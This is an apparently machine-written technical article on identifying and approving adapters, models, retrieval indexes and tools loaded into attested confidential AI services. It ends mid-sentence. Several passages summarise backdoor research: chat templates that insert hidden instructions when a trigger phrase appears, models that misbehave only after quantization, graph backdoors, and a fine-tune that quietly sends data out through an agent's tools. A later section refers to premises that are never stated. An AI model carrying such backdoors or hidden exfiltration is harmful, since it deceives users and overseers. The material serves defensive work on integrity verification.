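# Approving adapters, fine-tuned models, retrieval indexes and tools loaded into a running attested AI service

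## What an attested AI service proves at launch, and what it loads later

An attested AI service is an AI model running on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software the machine started with. The processor signs a statement identifying that software, which a client can check before sending anything confidential. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it as well as when it is stored or sent over a network. This matters for AI because customers of a language model usually send readable text to a machine somebody else owns.

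The processor makes its record at startup, but commercial AI services keep loading things for as long as they run. Customers upload small modifications to the model, whole retrained models, document collections for it to consult and programs for it to call. Any of these can change an answer without changing the proof. A service therefore needs a way to identify and approve such additions without proving everything again each time.

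### What the hardware protects

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer, and a cloud operator typically runs many of them on one physical server. The operator's control software can ordinarily read every VM's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory. According to the documentation of Tinfoil, a company that sells access to AI models hosted this way, neither the control software nor any other privileged program on the host can read or tamper with the memory's contents. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

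Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices, so encrypting the main processor's memory doesn't protect the model and the prompts once they move to the GPU. Confidential GPUs protect them there. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how such a GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it inside its own private memory, and encrypts the output before sending it back. The GPU also switches off debugging features and performance counters that an operator could use to watch the computation, and it signs evidence about itself. At Tinfoil, the confidential VM checks that evidence during start-up and refuses to start if the check fails, so a client who verifies the main processor has indirectly verified the GPU.

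These protections keep outsiders out but do nothing about code and data already inside. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists gaps that include a malicious program supplied by the model provider, vulnerable serving code, an application that writes customers' prompts into its own logs, and physical attack. Anyone relying on the protections therefore needs to know what is running inside.

### How a quote becomes a decision

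Attestation supplies some of that knowledge. As the machine starts, the hardware measures each piece of software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a different number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same number.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, documentation from a company that sells language models to businesses, walks through an example. The client's side sends the service a random number, and the service returns a quote, a statement signed under a key rooted in the hardware. The quote covers the measurements, the random number (so that nobody can replay an old quote) and a public encryption key that the VM generated for itself. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurements with its reference values, the expected measurements that somebody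 has supplied. An approval policy specifies acceptable measurements, signers and versions, and may add conditions, such as debugging being off. If everything passes, the client encrypts its request to the public key from the quote, so that only an attested VM holding the matching private key can read it.

Someone outside the service can run the verifier. For AMD hardware, Cohere's customers run it themselves. For Intel hardware, Intel runs it and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. Cohere publishes the reference values as signed releases, and outsiders can work out the expected measurements themselves by rebuilding the software from source.

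It is easy to mistake a fresh quote for a fresh inspection. The random number proves that the machine produced the quote just now. The measurements inside it still describe, for the most part, what the machine loaded when it started, which may have been weeks ago. (Some processors also have runtime registers, to which software can add further hashes after launch, but a program inside the machine has to do the adding.)

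### What arrives after launch

Tinfoil's start-up sequence shows where the hardware's own record stops:

1. The firmware starts, and the processor measures it.
2. The operating system's kernel and initial files load, and the processor measures those.
3. The boot code compares a configuration file with a hash carried in the kernel's start-up instructions, which the quote covers.
4. The machine attaches the disk that holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training.
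5. The web proxy and the model server start, and requests come in.

The weights load from disk after boot, so the processor does not measure them, according to Tinfoil's documentation. The measured start-up instructions tie them to the quote by fixing the configuration file, which contains a hash for the weights. The kernel checks every block it reads from the disk against that hash. This is sound engineering, but it requires the operator to know the weights before launch, so an adapter that a customer uploads later has no hash in that file.

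*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement for a vendor whose weights are secret but whose server software is open. The quote and its log cover the server, which then hashes whatever weights it loads and binds that hash into the evidence. A verifier can trust the hash because it has checked the code that computed it. The server is acting as a loader, and attesting a loader and then relying on what it reports can also cover files that nobody had seen when the machine started.

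Without such a report, the quote contains almost nothing about the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend writing the protected program as a generic loader, so that one program serves many models and rarely needs to change. This makes the reference values easier to maintain, but it also means that the launch measurement is the same whether the program has loaded a hospital's carefully tested model, a stranger's model, or no model at all.

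An artifact is anything that loads after launch and can change the output, and there are four common kinds. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the server applies on top of an unchanged base model. A fine-tuned model is a complete set of weights produced by further training, as large as the original. A retrieval index is a searchable store of a customer's documents, and the service adds relevant passages from it to the prompt. A tool is a program the model can call while answering, for example to look up an order, and its result also goes into the prompt.

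Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention retrieval and connections to outside sources, but they class what comes back as input and output data that the service must keep confidential. This is reasonable for protecting secrecy, but it seems to understate how much retrieved data can shape an answer, since a passage from an index can reverse a model's answer as thoroughly as a change of weights can.

### Adapters, and how one server applies many of them

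Most adapters in use on language models follow a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, called low-rank adaptation. A layer of a language model multiplies an input vector x by a large matrix of weights, W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning alters every number in W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose combined effect the server adds to the output:

y = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

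If W₀ takes k numbers in and gives d numbers out, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r is the rank. With a rank of 16 and an input of 4,096 numbers, A compresses the input to 16 numbers and B expands those 16 to d. A low rank means less to train and store, but also fewer independent ways for the adapter to alter the layer. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank goes up to 12,288.

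The scale, α/r, sets how strongly the correction is weighted relative to the base model. Hu and colleagues divided by r so that they would not have to retune other training settings whenever they changed the rank. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a confidential VM that runs one private adapter with r = 16 and α = 32, for a scale of 2. When they set the scale to zero and left the matrices in place, the test outputs matched the base model's token for token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so whether the same matrices have any effect depends on the scale.

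An operator can add BA permanently into W₀, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the base, but that copy of the model now serves only one customer. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the adapters separate instead. GPUs work efficiently when they perform the same multiplication on many inputs at once, so a server gathers requests into batches. Every request in the batch needs W₀x, so the server computes it for all of them together. It then computes BAx separately, using each customer's own A and B, and adds the result to W₀x. As *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, the individual adapters cannot join the shared multiplication, so Sheng and colleagues wrote special GPU code for them.

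This saves a lot of GPU memory. Sheng and colleagues keep all the adapters in the server's main memory and copy to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. On a single 80 GB GPU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and adapters of rank 8, their system handled 8.05 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A set-up that kept a merged copy of the model for each adapter had run out of memory by 100 adapters. In *Punica* (2023), a similar system, adding a customer only requires loading the new adapter's A and B, because the base model is already on the GPU.

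One GPU can process two customers' prompts at the same time with what are in effect two different models, even though the machine's launch measurements are the same for both.

Loading and removing adapters on a running server is now routine. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, compared the documentation of the main serving programs in November 2026. vLLM, SGLang, LoRAX, Ray Serve, AIBrix and NVIDIA's Dynamo all load adapters while running. TGI, which its developers have archived, accepts them only at start-up, as does KServe in the service type that Kliukovkin checked.

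According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, an operator can load an adapter into a running server by sending it a name and a file path. With an optional plugin, the server searches for an adapter the first time a customer's request includes a name it doesn't recognize, either in a local folder or on Hugging Face, the public model repository. Another option replaces an adapter's weights but keeps its name. *LoRA Adapters* warns that runtime loading carries security risks and should not be used in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

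SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes a server that allows up to eight adapters in a batch by default and evicts the least recently used one when GPU space runs out. Its tutorial replaces a rank-4 adapter with an unrelated rank-256 one under the same name, "lora0". According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, Dynamo fetches adapters from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face without a restart.

The literature on these systems uses "admission" to mean deciding whether the server has capacity for a request. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes a server that admits a request if the adapter is already in memory or will fit, and otherwise makes the request wait. Sheng and colleagues use admission control to drop requests that the server could not answer in time. None of the 62 research systems that Kliukovkin catalogued deals with the admission of untrusted adapters. Li and colleagues describe LoRATEE, a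 system outside that count, which keeps private adapters inside protected memory while an ordinary GPU does the base model's heavy multiplication. That design addresses who can read an adapter, which is a separate question from whether the service should accept it.

### A service with 1,000 customers

Suppose a company runs Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's openly available 8-billion-parameter model, for 1,000 customers. Each customer has one adapter, one retrieval index and two tools, which makes 4,000 artifacts around a single base model. The number of adapters is at the high end for published experiments, but not for practice. The median main experiment in Kliukovkin's survey used 20 adapters, but Kliukovkin also cites a production service with more than a thousand deployed for one model in one region.

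For a matrix with k inputs and d outputs, A holds r × k numbers and B holds d × r, for a total of r(k + d). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter model: 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. This sharing reduces the key and value outputs to 1,024, a quarter of the full width. Each layer has seven matrices, or projections, that an adapter can modify.

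| Projection | Inputs (k) | Outputs (d) | k + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| **Total per layer** | | | **81,920** |

At rank 16, the adapter has 16 × 81,920 = 1,310,720 numbers per layer, or about 42 million across 32 layers. At two bytes each, they take up 84 MB, roughly half a percent of the base model's 16 GB.

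These choices are common. In Kliukovkin's census of 7,051 public adapters, the median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters modified all seven projections. The median adapter file for an 8-billion-parameter model was 160 MiB, exactly the size of 41,943,040 numbers at four bytes each, the usual precision for storing adapters.

Together, the 1,000 adapters take up about 84 GB, which fits in the main memory of a large server. A thousand full fine-tuned models would take up about 16,000 GB.

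Approval is harder to scale. The simplest extension of launch attestation would hash the entire loaded service and publish one reference value for it, but each legitimate state of the service would then need its own value. Customers upgrade at different times, so if each of the 4,000 artifacts may be in either its current or its previous version, the service has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ legitimate states, a number with more than 1,200 digits. A list that approved each version separately would need only 8,000 entries. Even with one version of each artifact, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose which eight adapters out of 1,000 share a batch.

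If the operator permits only one state at a time, a verifier needs only the states that actually occur, which avoids the astronomical numbers, but the reference value still changes often. If every artifact changes once a month, the service goes through about 133 changes a day, or one every eleven minutes. After each change, all 1,000 customers need a new reference value, although the changed artifact matters to only one of them. Customers could also learn from the new values when others were making updates.

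Restarting the service for each change would be worse. The confidential VM that Li and colleagues built took 158 to 182 seconds from reboot to readiness with the 8-billion-parameter model. At 133 restarts a day, that is around six hours of downtime, though the figures would differ on other hardware. In their experiments, an automatic system update also changed three entries in the boot record, so the verifier's reference values no longer matched. The verifier refused the machine before the adapter's owner had released the decryption key, even though the hardware was fully patched. The refusal was correct, because nobody had approved the change. With a change every eleven minutes, such refusals would probably become the service's main source of outages.

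Li and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving each adapter its own VM. This is attractive for a single sensitive adapter, because the VM contains only what the adapter's owner approved. But serving 1,000 customers this way requires 1,000 copies of the same base model, when the reason for using adapters was to share one. Each of their VMs used 29 GiB of memory, even with the base weights compressed to four bits each. They also point out that putting several customers' adapters in one VM would require separate keys and separate caches of partly processed text for each customer.

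So the practical course is to keep one stable reference value for the platform and approve artifacts individually. To handle additions while the service is running, the approval policy could either list the exact hash of every permitted artifact (hash pinning) or accept any artifact that carries a valid statement from a named key (signed approval).

It also raises the question of who can truthfully vouch for an addition. In NVIDIA's division of responsibilities, the model provider defines the approved measurements, and a key-release authority keeps the reference values and the verifier's policy. This is clear when one firm supplies the model. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organisation that adapts a base model using its own data may itself be the model owner. The example then has up to 1,000 model owners besides Meta. Each knows how it trained its adapter and has an interest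 in having it accepted. The operator can confirm which bytes arrived but little about where they came from.

Measuring an 84 MB adapter by hashing it once, when it loads, takes little compute. But a customer who wants evidence about a particular answer may ask the service to hash the adapter again for every request, along with an index that could be many times larger and may have changed since that morning.

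## What has to be identified: weights, settings and the bytes actually used

Before a service can hash an adapter, somebody has to decide which bytes count as the adapter. A hash of the trained weights file alone doesn't identify what a customer is getting, because a server can apply the same file in ways that give very different answers.

### What the weight file leaves out

PEFT is a widely used library for training and loading adapters. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, saving an adapter produces a weight file, a configuration file and a README that the loader doesn't need. For a LoRA adapter, the weight file contains only the matrices A and B for each layer. The configuration file contains the rank, α, the list of layers to modify and the name of the base model.

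Editing the adapter's configuration file changes the model. Changing α from 32 to 320 makes the adapter's correction ten times as strong without altering any weights. The file also selects one of two formulas for the scale, α/r or α/√r (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026, *Audit Before You Merge*). With r = 16 and α = 32, the second formula gives a scale of 8 instead of 2, so one true-or-false entry can quadruple the correction. If an entry is missing, the library fills in its own default. Recording the values the loader actually uses is therefore safer than relying on a hash of the configuration file.

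Some settings belong to the server. For example, vLLM lets an operator restrict adapters to certain kinds of layer. In the example with 1,000 customers, the attention-output projection accounts for a tenth of each adapter's numbers (8,192 of 81,920 per unit of rank). Restricting adapters to that projection would discard the other nine tenths, but every file hash would still match. For models made of many specialized sub-networks, vLLM can accept two layouts of adapter file. Whoever loads the file declares which layout it uses, and vLLM doesn't check. A wrong declaration puts weights in the wrong places, and the model produces garbage with no error at load time.

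The base model is the easiest thing to get wrong. An adapter's configuration file identifies it by name, with an optional revision that is blank in Hugging Face's own examples. The loader described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* reads that name and loads whatever model it refers to. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 public adapters and found a base-model mismatch in 66% of those that would load. They also found an adapter listed for Llama 3.1 that its creator had trained on Llama 3. A check for wrongly shaped matrices or invalid numbers can't detect this kind of error. When they merged a set of adapters into Llama 3.1 8B, the model's score on a school mathematics test fell by 21.7 percentage points with the defective adapters included and by 9.2 without them. They attribute essentially all of the difference to the adapter with the wrong base.

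The damage can be less obvious. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that an adapter trained for Llama 3.1 8B did worse on several later versions of that model than on its original base, but those versions still did better with the adapter than without it. A customer could easily mistake such a mismatch for a mediocre adapter. A hash of the base model's weights would show whether the adapter was running on the model it was trained for.

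### Tokenizer, chat template and generation defaults

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and converts them into the numbers a language model works on. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a modified tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split. Such a change can affect only a few inputs. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) presents a modified tokenizer that defends against users who type imitations of the special markers that separate instructions from ordinary text. It produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer on every attack-free test prompt and differed only on forged markers. A harmful change could be just as hard to notice in everyday use.

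A chat template is a small program that runs on every request and arranges the conversation into the format the model learned in training. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen models without changing the weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted hidden instructions, and average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. They measured no loss when the phrase was absent, and Hugging Face's automated scans didn't flag the files. Hashing the template that comes with a model catches this, provided the server uses that template. vLLM's server has an option for supplying a different template at start-up and another, off by default, for trusting a template sent with a request.

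Generation defaults govern how the server picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. Modular, which makes AI serving software, documents a typical order of priority in which the user's values come first, then those in the model's generation file, then the software's own. In March 2025 a vLLM user found that the model Qwen2.5-VL had stopped varying its answers. ywang96 (2025), a member of the vLLM project, traced this to a change that made the server apply the model's generation file. The file limited the choice to the single most likely token, so raising the temperature, which normally makes output more varied, had no effect.

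Full fine-tuned models need the same checks. Those in formats such as ONNX, which package the computation graph (the list of operations to perform) with the weights, also need a check of the graph. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors placed in the graph, which a checksum of the weights can't detect, and recommends hashing the graph as well.

### A manifest for one adapter

A manifest brings these items together. For one of the 1,000 adapters in the example, it might contain the following:

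| Item | What the manifest records |
|---|---|
| Tensors | Hash of the 84 MB file, plus the names and shapes of its 448 matrices |
| Rank and scale | r = 16, α = 32, formula α/r, resulting scale 2 |
| Target layers | All seven projections in all 32 layers, with no restriction by the server |
| Base model | Hashes of the Llama 3.1 8B weight files, and their precision |
| Tokenizer | Hashes of its vocabulary and settings files |
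| Chat template | Hash of the template, and whether an operator or a request may replace it |
| Generation defaults | The values that apply when a user gives none |

A standard format exists for signing model files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signed list that can cover weights, configuration and tokenizer files, with a hash for each. Those files don't include the settings an operator chooses when starting the server, so a running service has to add them.

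A valid signature doesn't guarantee that it covers every necessary file. The signing library from the open-source project Sigstore lets the signer exclude files, and its example leaves out the README. A signer could exclude a chat template in the same way, and the signature would still verify. The loader therefore needs its own list of required items. The verifier in *BadEngram* (2026) rejects missing and additional files as well as altered ones. It was a response to an attack on models that look up information in a separate memory table. The attack altered the six tensors connecting the table to the model, so checking the table's own hash would not have detected the change.

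### Separate, merged and quantized copies

An adapter merged permanently into the base weights can give different answers from one kept separate, because computers round the merged weights. In exact arithmetic, the answers would be the same. Near 0.02, the common 16-bit format bf16 can store only values about 0.00012 apart, so if an adapter adds 0.00005 to a base weight of about that size, the sum rounds back to the original weight and the update is lost. The steps are coarser when the base model uses 8 or 4 bits per weight. Merging can then erase a small fine-tune, which *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives as one reason servers keep adapters separate.

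Merging an adapter may change average scores only slightly, but it can change individual outputs. In *BYOD* (2026), merging lowered the mean score on nine factual benchmarks by 0.4 points. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares 51 trained checkpoints in merged and separate form. Its rule, fixed in advance, required at least 99% of the answers to agree and the main results to stay within two percentage points. Only three checkpoints passed, and agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%. In *Sol-H3* (2026), merging an adapter into a video generator changed a dinosaur's appearance and a girl's hairstyle.

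A merged model is a separate artifact, a new 16 GB file whose hash has no visible relation to those of the base model and the adapter. Someone who has both files could repeat the merge and compare the results, if the software produces the same bytes each time.

A quantized copy of a model, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, also needs its own approval. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) identifies ten cases in which a quantized model kept acceptable quality scores while its refusal behavior got materially worse. There is no simple correction, because the earlier audits cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found effects in opposite directions for different models and methods. An attacker can also exploit quantization. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that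 appeared harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized, for example by writing insecure code.

Servers can quantize adapters too. Tran and Yu built one that can store adapter weights in 8 or 4 bits, and 6 of their 24 accuracy checks on adapters stored this way failed. If the loader hashes the original file and the server then quantizes it, the bytes in use differ from the approved bytes even without an attack. The manifest should list the conversions the server may make.

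### Whether an adapter needs approval

An approval policy should cover whatever determines the service's behavior, which includes adapters.

The second premise is mostly true. When Li and colleagues fitted an adapter to Llama 3.1 8B for extracting details from hotel and restaurant bookings, the share of dialogue turns the model got exactly right rose by nearly 49 percentage points, to 65.75%. Some adapters do almost nothing. Aharon and colleagues found a public "code" adapter whose effect was within rounding error, but identifying such adapters requires a check.

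The first premise is too broad, because prompts also determine behavior and nobody proposes approving every prompt. A more defensible rule would cover anything that persists from one request to the next and that the person reading the answer usually can't see. That includes adapters, chat templates and retrieval indexes, but not a question the user has just typed.

A customer might object that the adapter is only its own data, because the customer trained it, only the customer's requests use it, and the customer bears the loss if the answers are bad. This seems largely right for a company where only staff read the model's answers and the model has no tools. Such a company needs proof that the service used its adapter and no other, but it has little need for anyone else's permission.

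Many customers, though, have users of their own. A patient who asks a hospital's assistant a question didn't choose the adapter and can't inspect it. If the hospital advertises the service as attested, the patient may reasonably assume that the attestation covers the adapter trained to give medical answers.

Customers can also affect each other through shared caches. A server saves the intermediate results of processing a prompt, known as the KV cache, and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. An adapter changes those results. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined three programs that share this cache between servers and found that all three left the adapter out of the lookup key. One customer's request could therefore run with its own adapter on results computed with somebody else's. In their tests this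 reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64, with no attacker and no error message. The shared caches also ignored a value meant to keep customers apart, and an observer with a list of candidate prompts could identify another customer's prompt from response times with 93% accuracy.

Approving both adapters wouldn't have prevented either problem. As a remedy, Song and colleagues tested adding the missing information to the lookup key, which requires an identifier that is the same on every server. They warn that two servers may give the same adapter different internal numbers. Sample code from vLLM computes the number from the adapter's name, so new weights under an old name would get the old number. A hash of the manifest avoids both difficulties.

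Tools can extend harm to people outside the service. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model with a hidden behavior that sends data out through an AI agent's network access. Until something triggers it, this behavior can't be distinguished from the model's other abilities. Fogel and colleagues used altered templates to redirect the tools that agents called. Whoever owns the data or the system at the other end can be affected by what the customer loaded but has no say in that choice.

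So the objection limits how much approval a private adapter needs, but it doesn't hold for a service with outside users, shared caches or tools. Even where approval is justified, it requires more than a hash. A hash from a trusted source can establish that the bytes are the expected ones, as *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains, but not that the model behaves well.

### Approved, loaded and applied

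An artifact is approved if its manifest satisfies the policy. It is loaded if its bytes are in the memory that the model server uses. It is applied if it contributed to a particular response. A service can approve the right artifact but load the wrong bytes, or load the right artifact but apply the wrong one to a response.

An attacker can swap an adapter file after it is approved but before it is loaded. Suppose the loader opens a customer's adapter file, computes its hash and finds it on the approved list. The loader then passes the file's path to the model server, which opens the file again. Between the two openings, someone who controls the storage puts a different file at the same path. The server loads the substitute, but the records show an approved hash. *CWE-367*, in MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses, calls this a time-of-check time-of-use race condition. This is a serious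 problem for confidential VMs because the host operator, whom the hardware is supposed to keep out, often controls the storage. vLLM's command for loading an adapter into a running server takes a path, so checking the file first in a separate program would leave this gap.

The loader can close the gap by reading the file once into protected memory, hashing that copy and passing the same copy to the model server. Tinfoil's block-by-block check also closes it, but only for weights known at launch. Another gap can open when the weights move to the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that an attacker could alter a model after the main processor verifies it and before the GPU runs it. A confidential GPU narrows this gap by encrypting the transfer.

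Loaded adapters can also go unused without any attack. Some models that handle images or sound come with an adapter for each type of input, which vLLM can select automatically, but it allows only one adapter per prompt. If a prompt contains two types of input, each with its own default adapter, vLLM applies neither. An adapter with a scale of zero is also loaded but has no effect. In the shared-cache failure, the server applied the right adapter to the wrong intermediate results, so a record of what was applied should also cover any cached results that the server reused.

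### A private adapter verified by two parties

Li and colleagues tested many of these checks together in November 2026, in the Intel TDX service that runs one private adapter. A client has confidential prompts, a specialist firm owns the adapter, and a cloud operator whom neither trusts supplies the machine. The client must not see the adapter, and the firm must not see the prompts. Both agree beforehand on the base model, the tokenizer and the generation settings. The service then works as follows:

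1. The client and the adapter's owner each open their own encrypted connection and send a fresh random challenge.
2. The service returns a quote to each. It contains a hash of the challenge, the connection's public key, the session, the party's role, the workload's identifier and the record of how the machine started.
3. Each party checks the signature, the platform's security status and the software's measurements, and confirms that the hash matches its own connection, so that the operator can't divert its secrets to another machine.
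4. The owner releases the key that decrypts the adapter, which is itself a form of approval.
5. The service decrypts the adapter in protected memory, checks it and loads it.
6. The client sends its prompts.

Both parties' checks succeeded throughout 144 sessions over 12 restarts.

The loader reads the base weights, tokenizer, configuration and adapter into memory, hashes them there and gives those same bytes to the model software without reopening any path. It never writes the decrypted adapter to disk. Before attaching the adapter, it also checks the rank, the scale, and the name, shape and number type of each matrix (392 matrices for the smallest model).

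Li and colleagues tried to load adapter packages with a wrong identifier, hash, decryption key or size. For each of the three models, the software rejected all four before reporting itself ready. These tests ran on a local machine outside the TDX VM, so they are evidence that the checking code works, but not that it would withstand a hostile host. The zero-scale test was also local and covered only the two larger models and two prompts. At the normal scale the adapter changed the output, so it was active in those runs, but a later request would need its own evidence. The verifier's refusal after the automatic system update happened on the cloud VM itself.

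The protections didn't alter the answers. Li and colleagues ran the same model software in the same VM with and without the two-party service around it, using Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, all 400 booking-dialogue turns, 100 dialogue summaries and 32 sets of meeting minutes matched token for token. The software always chose the most likely token and handled one request at a time, which makes exact agreement easier. The service added about a quarter of a second per request on their larger VM.

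Agreement was slightly lower across different hardware. In a separate comparison using identical 8-billion-parameter weights, a confidential H20 GPU matched the VM's processor on 396 of 400 prompts, and an ordinary GPU matched it on 398. Li and colleagues attribute the ordinary GPU's differences to near-ties between candidate tokens. A customer who gets a different answer to the same prompt therefore can't conclude that the operator switched the adapter.

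The main limitation is that each VM holds one base model and one adapter. Once the loader has accepted that adapter, the server has no other customer's adapter to apply by mistake. A server that mixes eight customers' adapters in a batch must also apply the right one to each request, and Li and colleagues did not test that.

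## Attesting the platform once and its additions separately

A service can keep one stable reference value for its platform by dividing the evidence into two layers. Hardware evidence shows that a genuine processor started a known platform, including the loader that checks artifacts before admitting them. The loader then issues a separate statement about each artifact. With this arrangement, called two-layer attestation here, a customer checks the platform once and afterwards needs only the statements about its own artifacts. The example service would still change about 133 times a day, but each change would produce only one short statement for one customer.

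Layered attestation predates AI services. *RFC 9334*, a general design for remote attestation from the internet standards body IETF, describes how it works in an ordinary computer. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter the record of its own measurement, so the code in read-only memory signs that record or stores it where the bootloader can't change it. A loader that measures an adapter adds one more layer, and the chain ends there because an adapter is data and doesn't measure anything.

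Some services stop a layer short and, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes, don't measure the model into the attested state.

### From a quote to a statement about a new adapter

Suppose one of the 1,000 customers is a hospital that checks the platform in March and uploads a new adapter in April. Trust could pass from the processor to the adapter as follows:

1. The VM starts. The processor measures the first software to load, and each layer measures the next, up to and including the loader.
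2. The loader generates a pair of signing keys in protected memory and keeps the private one there.
3. The hospital sends a random challenge. The loader requests a quote and supplies a hash of the challenge and its public key, which the processor includes in the signed statement.
4. The hospital's verifier checks the quote, compares the loader's measurement with the reference value, and recomputes the hash from the public key it received. If they match, the key belongs to that loader.
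5. In April, the loader reads the new adapter into protected memory, hashes its parts, checks the manifest against the approval policy, and passes the same bytes to the model server.
6. The loader signs a statement containing the manifest's hash, the version of the policy and a serial number.
7. The verifier checks the signature using the public key it saved in March.

The processor is not involved in the last three steps. The hospital believes the April statement because the loader's code signs only what it has hashed and checked, and because the March quote showed that this code held the key. Someone therefore needs to have read the code, and the hospital also has to trust the chip maker and whoever runs the verifier.

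A quote alone isn't enough for this, however recent or detailed it is, because the host can act after the customer has checked it. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023), which presents the design behind Microsoft's confidential containers on Azure, describes such an attack. A malicious host can start exactly the containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) that a customer expects, wait until they have received the customer's secrets, and then load another container that opens the machine to remote attack.

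Johnson and colleagues fix the rules at launch. The quote includes the hash of a policy, in a field that can't change while the VM runs. A program inside the VM checks the policy before it attaches a disk, starts a process or carries out any other command from the host. If the starting state is acceptable and every permitted action keeps it acceptable, all later states are acceptable too. They call this an inductive proof. Its value depends on the policy, which the customer still has to read and accept.

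Their policy lists the hash of every permitted container layer. The list can't include the hash of an adapter the hospital hasn't trained yet, and changing the list means relaunching with a new quote. The fixed policy has to specify who may approve artifacts that weren't known at launch, and under what conditions, so that they can be admitted without a restart.

### How Omega divides the evidence

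In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, a system that applies two-layer attestation to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task and call tools to carry it out. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes Omega as one of the more complete designs.

Omega runs many agents in one confidential VM connected to a confidential GPU. AMD's processors can divide such a VM into privilege levels and stop software at a lower level from accessing the memory of a higher one. Omega uses three levels. A small program called the trusted monitor runs at the highest level. The middle level contains an operating layer and Omega's loader, called the orchestrator, which fetches agents and their components, starts them and produces evidence about them. The agents and the model server run at the lowest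 level.

Developers submit their work to a registry outside the VM. They submit an agent with a policy that limits what it may do, but the command for registering an adapter takes only the adapter. An application then chooses its base model and adapter by name, in separate commands. In one example, an agent that coordinates a financial analysis uses Llama 3 70B with an adapter called "coordinator-lora". Unless the adapter's files identify the base model it needs, these commands would not detect an adapter paired with the wrong base model.

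The monitor contains a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many computers use to record hashes. The processor measures the monitor, and the virtual TPM records hashes of the firmware, the operating layer and the orchestrator as they load. The monitor also holds the expected hashes of the firmware and the operating layer, and start-up continues only if both match.

A user checks this platform once. The user sends a random challenge, and Omega generates a key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret key from each other's public keys. Omega then obtains a quote covering the challenge, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of Omega's public key. The user verifies these along with the virtual TPM's record and completes the exchange. From then on, the shared key encrypts the user's requests.

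When an application runs for the first time, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy, hashes them, and keeps the hashes in protected memory. Attesting the model took almost 16 seconds in tests, so reusing the result saves time on later requests. Each request includes a new challenge and the user's policy. After the agent finishes, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, combines these with the stored hashes, and returns a short report with the answer. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation because it measures only what is new and reuses the earlier measurements.

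The report arrives with the result, so a user who finds an unexpected adapter hash can discard the answer but can't undo a payment the agent has already made. Omega validates an application before starting it, which makes an unexpected adapter less likely, but a cautious customer would want to approve the adapter hash before the first request.

If Omega authenticates the report with only the shared key, only the user can trust it, because the user also holds that key and could have forged the report. A hospital that may have to show an auditor which adapter gave some advice needs a signature from a key that only the loader holds, as in the seven steps above.

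### What the formal verification proved

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols and can prove that none exist within a given model. Their attacker can read, change and drop any message on the network, and may also obtain the secrets of compromised participants. The model allows any number of users and sessions at once. Tamarin proved two properties:

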